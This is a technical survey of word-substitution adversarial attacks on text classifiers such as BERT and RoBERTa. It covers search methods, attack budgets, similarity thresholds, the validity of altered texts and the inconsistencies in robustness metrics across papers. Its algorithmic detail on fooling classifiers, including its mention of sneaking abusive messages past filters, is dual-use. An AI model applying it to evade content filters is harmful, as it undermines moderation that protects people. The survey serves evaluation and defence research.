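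TextBugger makes changes that look like typing errors or are hard to spot. It may replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or with a character of similar shape. In the version that Roth and colleagues describe, it can also replace whole words with nearby words in an ordinary word-vector space, an option missing from the toolkit's list. On longer texts it narrows the search before ranking words. According to *SEP-Attack* (2026), it first identifies the important sentences and then replaces words within them. This suits film reviews, which often contain a few sentences of opinion among many of plot summary.

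BERT-Attack ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it. It then uses the language model BERT, rather than TextFooler's fixed list of neighbours, to predict which words would fit a position, and it can build a candidate from several word pieces. The candidates therefore suit the surrounding sentence, so "club" is less likely to be replaced with "stick" when it means an organization. A candidate can still change the sentence's meaning, since both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit the gap in "The acting was ___". BAE, another attack from 2020, also draws replacements from BERT and can insert new words. Both attacks have to run the language model for every text because a word's candidates depend on its context, so the attacker can't store them for reuse.

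PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, changes the ranking to account for the available synonyms. It multiplies the drop in confidence when an "unknown" symbol replaces a word by the largest drop that any of the word's synonyms achieves. An influential word therefore moves down the list if none of its synonyms lowers confidence much. The attack has to try the synonyms of every word before replacing any of them, which takes more queries. Yoo and colleagues tested both rankings with the same synonyms on one-sentence film reviews, where the PWWS ranking raised success against BERT from 53.6% to 73.6% and queries per successful attack from 59 to 205. For names, PWWS uses a replacement of the same type that is common in texts with a different label. In a news item about football, for example, it could insert a city that appears mostly in World reports.

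DeepWordBug misspells words without considering their meaning. To rank the words in a text, it computes a "head score", which compares the classifier's output on everything before a word with its output once the word is added, and a "tail score", which does the same with everything after the word. It then alters a letter or two in the highest-ranked words, such as changing "striker" to "strikre". A classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats the misspelling as an unknown word, so the edit has much the same effect as deleting the word, though most people hardly notice it. BERT breaks unfamiliar words into pieces and may still recover some of the meaning. *RTD-Guard* leaves letter-level attacks out of its tests on the grounds that a spell-checker often filters them out.

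### Greedy search against populations of texts

All five attacks work on one altered text at a time and keep each change they make, so they can fail if the best first swap is not part of any successful combination. Other search methods keep several altered texts at once. The simplest is beam search, which at each step tries every permitted swap in each text it holds and keeps the best few results for the next step.

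The genetic algorithm that Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, and that Yoo and colleagues rebuilt, starts with a population of 60 copies of the original text, each with one word replaced. In every round, it draws pairs of parents at random, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier. It builds a child from each pair by taking each word from one parent or the other at random, then replaces one more word with the most damaging substitute. The best text survives unchanged into the next round. Mixing parents can combine two swaps that have little effect on their own, and poor early choices can be dropped along the way. The attack gives up after 20 rounds without success.

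A 2020 attack adapted particle swarm optimisation to text. It also starts with 60 texts and runs for up to 20 rounds. Each text mutates at random and takes words from its own best version so far and from the swarm's best version so far. The swarm therefore spreads out at first and later gathers around promising combinations of words.

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, which uses greedy search, than Alzantot's group did for the genetic attack, but TextFooler also accepted looser synonyms, so the results didn't show which search method was better. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared the two search methods under the same constraints, against BERT on 1,000 one-sentence film reviews. Under TextFooler's constraints, genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the reviews and greedy search on 91.1%. Genetic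 search used 3,225.7 queries on average, about 42 times as many as greedy search, which used 77.0. Under much stricter constraints, the success rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and genetic search used over 160 times as many queries as greedy search.

TextFooler's apparent lead therefore came from its constraints. The four-point advantage of genetic search is hard to generalise, because the same work elsewhere reports 86.6% for TextFooler against BERT on the same dataset, and its two TextFooler figures differ by more than four points.

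Yoo and colleagues made a broader comparison, covering three search spaces and several datasets, but not IMDB or AG News. Yelp is the closest to IMDB because its reviews are long. The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. Each column is a search space with a different source of synonyms. WordNet lists synonyms directly, while HowNet breaks words down into small units of meaning.

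| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

In 15 comparisons by Yoo and colleagues, genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm was the most successful method on Yelp, but on average across the study it beat beam search by only 1.2% and used more than six times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and greedy search with ranked words for longer ones. By that rule, greedy search suits IMDB reviews, while AG News items are short enough for either method.

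In the table, attack success varies far more with the search space than with the search method. Switching from word vectors to HowNet while keeping the same search method raises success by 49 to 58 percentage points, whereas the best and worst methods within a search space are 7 to 21 points apart. The columns also use slightly different similarity checks, so not all of the difference between them comes from the synonyms. Even so, a score against "greedy search" or "genetic search" means little unless the researchers also say which replacements the attack could use.

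### Searching with labels alone

Without probabilities, an attack can't rank words by deletion, so label-only attacks usually start by replacing many words at random until the label changes. The resulting adversarial example has far too many changes, so they then try restoring the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label is still wrong.

In the headline about the striker, a random start might replace "striker", "rejects", "offer" and "club" together and change the prediction to Business. The attack restores "rejects" and the prediction stays Business, so the original word can remain. Restoring "club" returns the prediction to Sports, so that replacement has to stay. The final text is close to the boundary between the two labels and contains only the changes needed to keep the prediction at Business. Each attempt to restore a word takes a query, so the main design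 problem is reducing the number of queries.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) traces this approach to a 2020 genetic attack that recombined texts already over the decision boundary. Later attacks estimate the direction of the boundary. LeapAttack, as *SEP-Attack* describes it, estimates the boundary's position from random samples and gradually moves the text towards it. HQA-Attack looks for intermediate words between the original word and its replacement that bring the text closer to the original meaning while keeping the wrong label. Others fit a simple model to the victim model's predictions on nearby texts and use it to rank words. This line of attacks continued in 2026 with *OASIS* and Guo and colleagues' LBA.

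### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to reduce the number of queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* keeps the usual two stages of selecting a word and modifying it, but uses fewer queries for the selection. Its methods combine GreedySelect, which tests every word as TextFooler does, with BinarySelect, which repeatedly halves the text to find an influential word. BinarySelect takes fewer queries than GreedySelect but can miss the most influential word.

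Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, do most of the searching in advance. They first attack many IMDB reviews with a modified TextFooler and record which word swaps change the label. They score a swap higher if it lowers the model's confidence more and has worked more often, and lower if it does more damage to the meaning. The two dictionaries they build, one for positive reviews and one for negative, have little in common. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can change a positive prediction to negative, but the reverse swap seldom helps on a negative review. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring swaps until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary.

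They compared this attack with eight older ones on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with BERT as the victim. The table shows most of the results:

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 100.00% | 8.13% | 104,624 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.58% | 4.23% | 787 |
| E2A (2021) | 99.36% | 4.07% | 39 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 14.06% | 107 |
| PWWS | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,439 |
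| TextBugger | 91.85% | 7.43% | 735 |
| BAE | 55.31% | 3.01% | 805 |
| New attack, dictionary from the victim | 99.70% | 5.35% | 27 |
| New attack, dictionary from a similar model | 99.29% | 4.98% | 30 |

E2A, which comes closest in query count, also learns in advance which words matter, but does not score the replacements. The figure of 27 queries excludes the attacks used to build the dictionary, many of which were run on the model under test. The last row is fairer to the defender because those attacks were run on a different model, and the result is almost as good. Enhos and colleagues also took the reviews for building the dictionary from the full IMDB collection, so these may have included some of the reviews they attacked later.

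The victim model in the table was trained on only 1,000 reviews instead of the usual 25,000, which may help explain why nearly every attack succeeded. TextFooler needs one query per word just to rank the words, yet its 107 queries are fewer than the number of words in a typical review, so either the texts were much shorter than usual or the count leaves out some queries. The leading attacks' success rates differ too little to matter, since the classifier was correct on no more than about 1% of the reviews after any of them. The researchers did not test on AG News.

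Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) returned to genetic search with GAversary, which they present in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. GAversary picks words at random instead of ranking them. To replace one, it masks the word and uses the vectors of up to four words on either side to find candidates that suit the context. It sets no limit on part of speech or on similarity to the original. On AG News, they ran it against BERT beside BAE and A2T, a fast attack that ranks words by the victim's gradients:

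| Attack on AG News | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14% | | |
| A2T | 82.86% | 7.70% | 27 |
| BAE | 81.55% | 7.28% | 123 |
| GAversary | 73.17% | 12.26% | 218 |

GAversary reduced accuracy the most of the three attacks, by changing more words. But in 2019 TextFooler had reduced BERT's accuracy on the same dataset to 12.5% by changing 22.0% of the words. The victims and settings differed, so the results are only roughly comparable, but a gap of 60 points leaves little reason to think that GAversary is the stronger test. On one-sentence film reviews, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51%. Anyone repeating the experiment will have to guess at some settings, since the description mentions a population of 60 texts and the list of settings gives 20.

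Other recent work questions the use of fixed candidate lists. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) criticizes TextFooler and BERT-Attack for choosing replacements by general rules instead of learning the weaknesses of the particular model they attack. Its own attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting* rewrites whole sentences, so it falls outside the word-substitution test on which IMDB and AG News scores are usually based.

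### Why defence papers keep using the older attacks

Research on defences has hardly used these newer attacks. *RTD-Guard* (March 2026) uses TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler, all from 2019 or 2020, and describes them as state of the art. *destroR* (2025), a study of classifiers for Bangla, calls TextFooler and BAE standard baselines.

Convenience explains much of this. TextAttack runs any of its built-in attacks with a single command and came with 82 trained models to run them on. It also handles details that researchers easily get wrong, such as word boundaries. Some earlier programs mishandled these and could turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack stores the victim model's outputs to avoid querying the same text twice, which made the genetic attack five times as fast. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) credits TextAttack and OpenAttack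 with making comparisons between attacks reproducible. But neither library has kept up with newer attacks, so researchers have to find the code for those and adapt it to their own models. Singh and colleagues built GAversary inside TextAttack, which should make it easier to reuse than most newer attacks.

Comparability matters in the choice of attack, as it does in the choice of datasets. The published scores for older defences come from TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and PWWS, so a group that used a newer attack would have to rerun those defences to compare results. Greedy attacks also need less computation. At the rates Enhos and colleagues measured, attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews takes over 100 million queries with particle swarm and under a million with BERT-Attack.

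Older attacks are not necessarily weak, as TextFooler's results against BERT show, and the choice among them can matter more than their age. BAE changed the label of only 55% of the reviews in Enhos and colleagues' test, and the stricter version of TextFooler succeeded on only 13.9% of IMDB reviews when Morris and colleagues ran it against an undefended BERT. If a classifier keeps most of its accuracy under either of these attacks, its defence may have contributed little.

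## The limits placed on an attack: similarity, candidate words, changed words and queries

The stricter version of TextFooler, which Morris and colleagues built, searches in the same way as the original but accepts fewer rewordings, so its low success rate comes from its limits. A robustness score therefore means little without the attack budget behind it. In 2021, Li and colleagues set a common budget for IMDB and AG News, with four limits. For a text x of L words and an altered version x′:

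- The similarity score, Sim(x, x′), must be at least 0.84.
- The attack may try at most K = 50 candidate words at each position.
- The modification rate, ρ = (number of positions where x and x′ have different words) / L, may not exceed 0.3 on AG News or 0.1 on IMDB.
- The attack may make at most K × L queries.

For a text of average length, the limits allow the following:

| | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
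| Words in the text | 44 | 208 |
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Words the attack may change | 13 | 20 |
| Queries the attack may make | 2,200 | 10,400 |

### Where the numbers come from

Li and colleagues chose the candidate limit (K) and the modification rate by experiment. They ran five greedy attacks (TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, PWWS and DeepWordBug) against an undefended BERT and varied one limit at a time. On AG News, with the modification rate held at 0.3, accuracy under attack fell as K rose, but by less each time. It had almost stopped falling at 50, so they chose that value. The same procedure gave a K of 50 for IMDB, and modification rates of 0.3 for AG News and 0.1 for IMDB.

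Once the curve is flat, allowing more candidate words no longer helps the attacker much. A flat curve doesn't show that the altered texts keep their meaning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a word's 50 neighbours may not all be synonyms. The curve may also flatten later for a defended model, which might withstand the ten best candidates but fail on the fortieth. Li and colleagues say the attacks in this experiment took most of their synonyms from GloVe, a set of ordinary word vectors. In the benchmark itself they gave attackers counter-fitted vectors, so a limit tuned on GloVe neighbours may not suit it.

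Many attacks do not limit how many words they change, and sometimes replace every word in a text. Li and colleagues capped the modification rate partly because they thought such attacks were too difficult for defences to resist. They also limited queries, both because almost no model stays accurate when an attacker can query it on a large scale and to keep the benchmark's running time down.

### Which attacks the query cap restrains

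The cap of K × L queries hardly affects a greedy attack, which visits each word at most once and tries at most K candidates for it. TextFooler needs one query for the original text, L for the deletions and at most K × L for the candidates. For a 44-word news item with K = 50, the maximum is 1 + 44 + 2,200 = 2,245 queries, just above the cap of 2,200. In practice TextFooler uses far fewer, because it skips stop words and filters out many candidates before querying the model.

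The limit on changed words usually stops a greedy attack before the query cap does. If TextFooler found a useful replacement for every word it tried, it would use up its 13 changes on an AG News item after at most 1 + 44 + 13 × 50 = 695 queries. On an IMDB review, 20 changes would take at most 1,209. It can exceed these figures only by spending queries on words that it then leaves unchanged. Against the undefended BERT, TextFooler averaged 317 queries on AG News and 488 on IMDB, or 14% and 5% of the caps. Even against the defences that required the most queries, the averages stayed below a third of the cap on both datasets, although individual texts may have come closer.

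In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran four automated attacks against RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews. Particle swarm averaged 140,956 queries per successful example, more than thirteen times the cap for a review of average length, while TextFooler averaged 515.

The effect of a query cap on genetic attacks depends on the length of the text. Mozes and colleagues used a faster variant of the genetic attack, which averaged 3,558 queries when it succeeded and 8,069 when it failed, both within the IMDB cap. Morris and colleagues attacked one-sentence reviews of about 20 words, on which genetic search averaged about 3,226 queries. A cap of K × L would have allowed only 1,000 queries on those reviews.

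Li and colleagues tried both kinds of attack in preliminary runs and left them out because they were slow and did badly under the cap. Their benchmark therefore does not test a classifier against an attacker with plenty of time.

### What a similarity of 0.84 means

Li and colleagues did not tune the similarity threshold. They took it from the TextAttack toolkit, whose programmers had derived it from an oddity in the original TextFooler program. Comments in the source code of TextAttack explain the calculation. Angular similarity is normally 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the vectors of the two texts. The TextFooler program left out the division by π and required 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which allows angles of up to 0.5 radians. On the normal scale, that limit is

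1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841

Li and colleagues describe their 0.84 threshold as a cosine, but they built their benchmark on TextAttack and so probably used the angular version. An angular threshold of 0.84 allows an angle of about 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.88. A cosine threshold of 0.84 allows about 33 degrees, so anyone who programmed the check from their description would get a slightly looser one.

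The same confusion may affect older figures. Jin and colleagues reported an average similarity of 0.57 for AG News, which seems very low for a cosine. If they calculated it with the formula in their program, 0.57 corresponds to an angle of 0.43 radians and a cosine of 0.91.

TextAttack's version of the check is also narrower than the formula Sim(x, x′) ≥ 0.84 suggests. It compares 15-word windows around a replacement rather than whole film reviews, and it skips texts shorter than the window. Like Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, it compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original.

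Jin and colleagues tested how much their similarity check mattered by removing it. BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB and from 11.5% to 6.2% on one-sentence film reviews. The check did remove some bad candidates. With it, TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot", and without it to "melrose mise". But the check is loose, since removing it lowered accuracy on IMDB by only about two percentage points.

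### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

To check whether readers agree with the similarity scores, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one beside its original to ten people. The readers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed that a valid example should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and those of the 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70.

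Jin and colleagues had obtained a much better result for TextFooler on one-sentence reviews, an average of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, when they asked people whether the original and altered sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two texts similar when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. In one of their examples, TextFooler kept most of a sentence's words but removed its praise by turning a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

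The attacks also damaged grammar. An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "A grating, emaciated flick". Readers shown a mix of real and altered one-sentence reviews correctly told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

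Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that readers would accept. They first showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping one for the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between word vectors at 0.90. Keeping that value fixed, they generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 examples at each. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the examples preserved the original meaning. This threshold isn't directly comparable to TextFooler's 0.84, because Morris and colleagues measured sentence similarity with a different encoder, a version of BERT trained for that task.

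The stricter version of TextFooler uses both thresholds and rejects any replacement that adds a grammar error. The results against BERT on IMDB were as follows:

| | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for preserved meaning | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Examples with added grammar errors | 52.8% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | 85.0% | 13.9% |

The 0% was guaranteed, because the same checker did the filtering and the counting. The fall in success rate is the important result. Morris and colleagues removed one limit at a time to find the cause, and most of the fall came from the word threshold, which excludes loose synonyms. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was 87.1%, slightly above the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 was still in force. The rate was 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar check, the latter barely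 higher than with all the limits in place.

Readers could have accepted many of the examples even though the average score was 3.41, so these results do not show that some 70% of IMDB reviews have only invalid adversarial examples. Strict thresholds also reject good rewordings along with bad ones. TextFooler fooled BERT on one negative review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Most readers would probably accept that change, but the stricter version found no adversarial example for the same review. The thresholds are also based on averages, and on Yelp the stricter version's examples averaged 3.94, just short of the proposed standard. Morris and colleagues rated only texts with sentiment labels, so it is unknown whether thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 would suit AG News, which contains many names.

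### One name for several attacks

The word threshold had the largest effect, but published values for TextFooler differ. Jin and colleagues give a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7. Morris and colleagues give 0.5, and TextAttack also uses 0.5. According to comments in TextAttack's code, the released TextFooler program and some tests point to 0.5 rather than the paper's value. A cosine of 0.7 allows two word vectors to be up to 46 degrees apart, 0.5 allows 60 degrees, and the stricter version's 0.9 allows 26 degrees.

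The versions differ in other ways too. TextAttack, for instance, lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which the part-of-speech filter that Jin and colleagues describe would rule out. The table sets out the main limits in four versions:

| Version of TextFooler | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Cap on changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, as described | 0.7 | Not stated | None |
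| TextAttack | 0.5 | 0.84, angular | None |
| Li and colleagues | Not stated | 0.84 | 30% or 10% |
| Morris and colleagues, stricter version | 0.9 | 0.98, different encoder | None |

Only the last version usually has its own name, TFAdjusted. "TextFooler" in a results table could refer to any of the other three, or possibly to other settings the researchers chose themselves.

### How many altered texts are valid

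Later studies estimate that anywhere from about a tenth to over nine-tenths of adversarial examples are valid. These studies asked readers different questions about different texts.

The lowest estimate comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built from the GLUE language-understanding tasks, which include neither IMDB nor AG News. Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to these tasks, filtered the results, and concluded that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or also misled human readers. On single sentences from film reviews, for instance, TextFooler fooled the models 95.4% of the time before filtering and 9.0% after it.

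The 90% figure overstates the problem, because much of the filtering did not depend on human readers. Wang and colleagues first discarded examples that fooled the model they were made for but not two others, although such examples can still be good attacks on the first model. They also discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. These automatic steps removed 60% to 80% of all examples before anyone read them.

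Five people then labelled each remaining example, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. About 30% to 40% of these examples failed because too few people agreed, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. This step therefore removed 50% to 70% of the examples, even though they had all already met the 15% limit on changed words, half the limit that Li and colleagues set on AG News.

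The results on IMDB are much better. Mozes and colleagues had readers rate the sentiment of altered reviews, but did not ask them whether each change preserved the meaning. The ratings matched the original label in 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks, compared with 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for both BAE and particle swarm. These shares may be a little high because the researchers left out texts that readers rated exactly neutral.

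To test whether people could do better than attack programs, researchers asked 43 crowdworkers to make RoBERTa misclassify IMDB reviews by replacing single words while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers could see which words the classifier relied on and how each change affected its confidence. They succeeded on 48.8% of reviews, compared with 86% in a practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar. But only 58% of the reviews that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment. Multiplying 48.8% by 58% gives valid adversarial examples for about 28% of reviews, compared with about 92% for TextFooler.

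People used far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 per success, not counting those that identified the influential words. They also damaged the grammar less often than TextFooler did, but their texts did not read significantly more naturally. They evidently found it hard to preserve meaning, as instructed, while also trying to fool the classifier.

A review can keep its overall sentiment even when an attack distorts the meaning of one sentence, which helps to reconcile these results with those of Morris and colleagues. One reviewer wondered how big stars could appear in one of the "dullest" films ever, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". This made the phrase mean almost the opposite, but readers still gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment score because its other remarks were clearly negative. The change produced a valid adversarial example under the usual definition, which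 requires only the label to stay the same, but a reader asked whether it preserved the meaning would probably say no. Short texts are more vulnerable to this problem, since one bad replacement can remove the only evidence for the label.

*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) again found few valid examples. Annotators judged valid 25.5% of the texts from an attack that uses a language model to suggest replacements, 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from one that adds typing errors. Chen, Gao and colleagues count an example as invalid if its meaning changes, even if its label might still be correct. Some of their examples are invalid by either standard, such as a positive review in which BERT-Attack changed the opening words "I love the way" to "I hate the way".

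Chen and colleagues also tested which automatic measures predict validity. They sorted examples into five levels by sentence similarity, grammar errors, perplexity (how unlikely a language model finds the text) or degree of change, and compared the levels with human judgements. Only the degree of change followed the human ratings fairly consistently. This favours a cap on changed words over a similarity threshold. However, the pattern is only a tendency, and a cap can still allow invalid examples, because changing a single word, such as "love" to "hate", can reverse the meaning.

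### Attackers who need not obey

The case for strict limits is that they keep the labels correct, so the test does not penalise a classifier for responding to a real change in meaning. Under the loosest settings, a researcher might improve a model's score by making it less sensitive to meaning.

A real attacker, however, has no reason to keep within a similarity of 0.84. Someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter needs the victim to understand it, but clumsy grammar or obvious misspellings may not matter. Morris and colleagues accept that some situations call for fewer or looser limits, such as when people download a pirated document, know that someone has altered it, and don't mind as long as the content is intact. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker, though, does need good grammar. Chen and colleagues go further and drop the requirement that changes be hard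 to notice. They also object to using one similarity threshold for every attack, since it may reject a text full of typing errors that any reader would understand.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different limits. Every attacker has to keep the text's original label correct, because an altered text that no longer carries the intended message is useless even if it fools the classifier. Grammar, naturalness and the number of changed words matter only if someone might notice and object. The query cap represents how much access the attacker has to the model, and an attacker with a copy of the model can ignore it. A failed attack under Li and colleagues' limits is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would withstand someone who can run particle swarm for a day or rewrite 40% of a news item without changing its topic.

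Chen and colleagues report accuracy at several degrees of change rather than choosing a single cap. RoBERTa correctly classified 95.3% of a set of short film-review texts before any attack. Under a score-based attack that added typing errors, its worst-case accuracy was 66.3% at a degree of 0.05, 29.7% at 0.2 and 5.8% at 0.6. Their final score gives the most weight to small changes, which are more likely to be valid.

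## Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

The scores that researchers report after running an attack within its budget come from three counts:

- N is the number of texts in the sample.
- M is the number of those texts that the model classifies correctly before the attack.
- S is the number of those M texts on which the attack succeeds.

From these, researchers calculate four percentages:

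- clean accuracy: C = M / N
- accuracy under attack: A = (M − S) / N
- attack success rate: R = S / M
- performance drop rate: D = (C − A) / C

The performance drop rate is the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. Since C − A = S / N, dividing by C gives S / M, so D is the same number as R. It also follows that

A = C × (1 − R)

so anyone who knows two of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate can work out the third.

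D and R differ if researchers prepare the altered texts in advance, for instance by attacking another model, and then run the classifier on all of them. Some alterations will then correct the classifier's mistakes, and if G texts change from wrong to right, D becomes (S − G) / M, which is lower than the success rate. D also loses its meaning if the two accuracies come from different systems. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) reports 83.2% accuracy on IMDB for a defended classifier under TextFooler, and 80% for the same classifier without the defence, before any attack. Those two figures would give a drop rate of −4%.

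### Which texts count

Li and colleagues define the success rate as the number of texts successfully altered divided by "all texts attempted". But their 88.8% for the undefended BERT on IMDB is (92.1 − 10.3) / 92.1, the drop in accuracy under attack divided by the original accuracy, so "attempted" must exclude the texts BERT misclassified before the attack.

Other definitions differ or leave the denominator unclear. *TextDecepter* (2020), which introduced a label-only attack, defines the success rate as accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it. That is S / N, with every text in the denominator. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) divides successes by the "total number of attacks", which could mean all texts or only those classified correctly before the attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending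 Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts only correctly classified texts, on the grounds that clean accuracy would otherwise confound the result.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "accuracy". *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) tests ATINTER, a defence that rewrites each text before classification, and reports "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 minus the attack success rate. *S-GBT* uses the usual term, "accuracy under attack", but measures it only on texts that were correctly classified before the attack.

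Take an invented model that classifies 800 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack that succeeds on 400 of the 800.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, Li and colleagues | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Success rate, Li and colleagues | 400 / 800 | 50% |
| Success rate, *TextDecepter* | 80% − 40% | 40% |
| Adversarial accuracy, Gupta and colleagues | 100% − 50% | 50% |
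| Accuracy under attack, *S-GBT* | about 500 / 1,000 correctly classified texts | 50% |

A model with 80% clean accuracy can score 40% under an attack when accuracy is measured over all tested texts, and 50% under the same attack when it is measured only over the texts the model classified correctly beforehand. Multiplying the second figure by clean accuracy gives the first. For example, ATINTER's adversarial accuracy of 73.0% against TextFooler on AG News, with a clean accuracy of 94.7%, means the classifier got about 69% of all tested texts right under attack. The conversion changes a score by less than ten points when clean accuracy is above 90%, but it can change the ranking of models with lower clean accuracy.

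The formula can also be used to check published tables. Dividing accuracy under attack by 1 − R gives the model's clean accuracy on the attacked sample, which should be close to its clean accuracy on the full test set. One row of Li and colleagues' results reports an accuracy under attack of 45.2% and a success rate of 55.3%. Together they imply a clean accuracy of 101%, so at least one figure is wrong. A success rate of 52.5% would fit the reported clean accuracy of 95.2%.

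A less obvious mismatch appears in the results for RanMASK, a defence that classifies many copies of a text with random words hidden. Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.3% on IMDB, but the results under all three of their attacks imply a clean accuracy of about 86.5%. A gap of about six points on 1,000 texts is too large to be due to chance. The reported clean accuracy may come from a different setting of the defence than the one they attacked.

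### How a less accurate model can have a lower success rate

Suppose model A classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack succeeds on 540 of those 900. The attack success rate is 60%, and 360 texts are still classified correctly, so accuracy under attack is 36%. If model B classifies 600 of the 1,000 texts correctly and the attack succeeds on 240 of them, the attack success rate is 40%, but accuracy under attack is also 36%.

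Model B looks more robust by success rate because it misclassified many of the fragile texts before any attack, and those texts are counted in neither S nor M. The success rate is R = 1 − A / C, where A is accuracy under attack and C is clean accuracy, so if two models have the same accuracy under attack, the one with the lower clean accuracy has the lower success rate.

This happened in Gupta and colleagues' tests on MNLI, where a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. SampleShielder, a defence that removes random parts of the input, had an adversarial accuracy of 41.7% under BAE, compared with 19.3% for BERT with no defence. But its clean accuracy was only 41.4%, compared with 83.5% for BERT. Gupta and colleagues point out that this is close to random, since guessing gives about 33%. Multiplying each model's two accuracies gives the share of all texts it classifies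 correctly under attack, which is 17% for SampleShielder and 16% for BERT. The defence appears to double robustness, but the number of correct answers is almost the same.

The S-GBT method trains a network to change its output gradually as the input changes, by penalising both steep slopes and sharp curves. It builds on GBM, which penalises only the slopes and which Bouri and Saoud (2025) introduced in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. The IMDB comparison in *S-GBT* repeats the GBM results from that paper unchanged. Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 random test texts and did not limit their definition to texts the model classified correctly before the attack, so the two sets of figures may have different denominators.

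The convolutional network's clean accuracy was 79.4% with S-GBT and 90.2% with GBM. The table shows the scores under three attacks, converted to shares of all texts, for both possible meanings of the GBM figures.

| Convolutional network on IMDB | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-GBT, as reported | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| S-GBT, share of all texts | 63.8% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
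| GBM, if the reported figures cover all texts | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| GBM, if they cover only correctly classified texts | 68.8% | 69.1% | 76.0% |

In the reported figures, S-GBT leads GBM by four to eight points. As a share of all texts, it trails GBM under every attack on either reading of the figures, although the gaps in the last row are small enough that chance could explain two of the three. On the other network, a bidirectional LSTM, which method does better depends on whether GBM's figures cover all texts. S-GBT keeps 76% to 82% of all texts correct. GBM keeps 77% to 84% if its figures cover all texts, but only 69% to 76% if they don't.

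One row of the comparison suggests that the older figures cover all texts. In that row, a convolutional network trained with Jia and colleagues' interval method has 76% accuracy under attack and 81.7% clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues measured 75.0% accuracy under attack across all texts, with 81% clean accuracy. If the 76% covered only correctly classified texts, accuracy across all texts would be only 62%, far below both their measurement and the 74.2% they proved for their own network.

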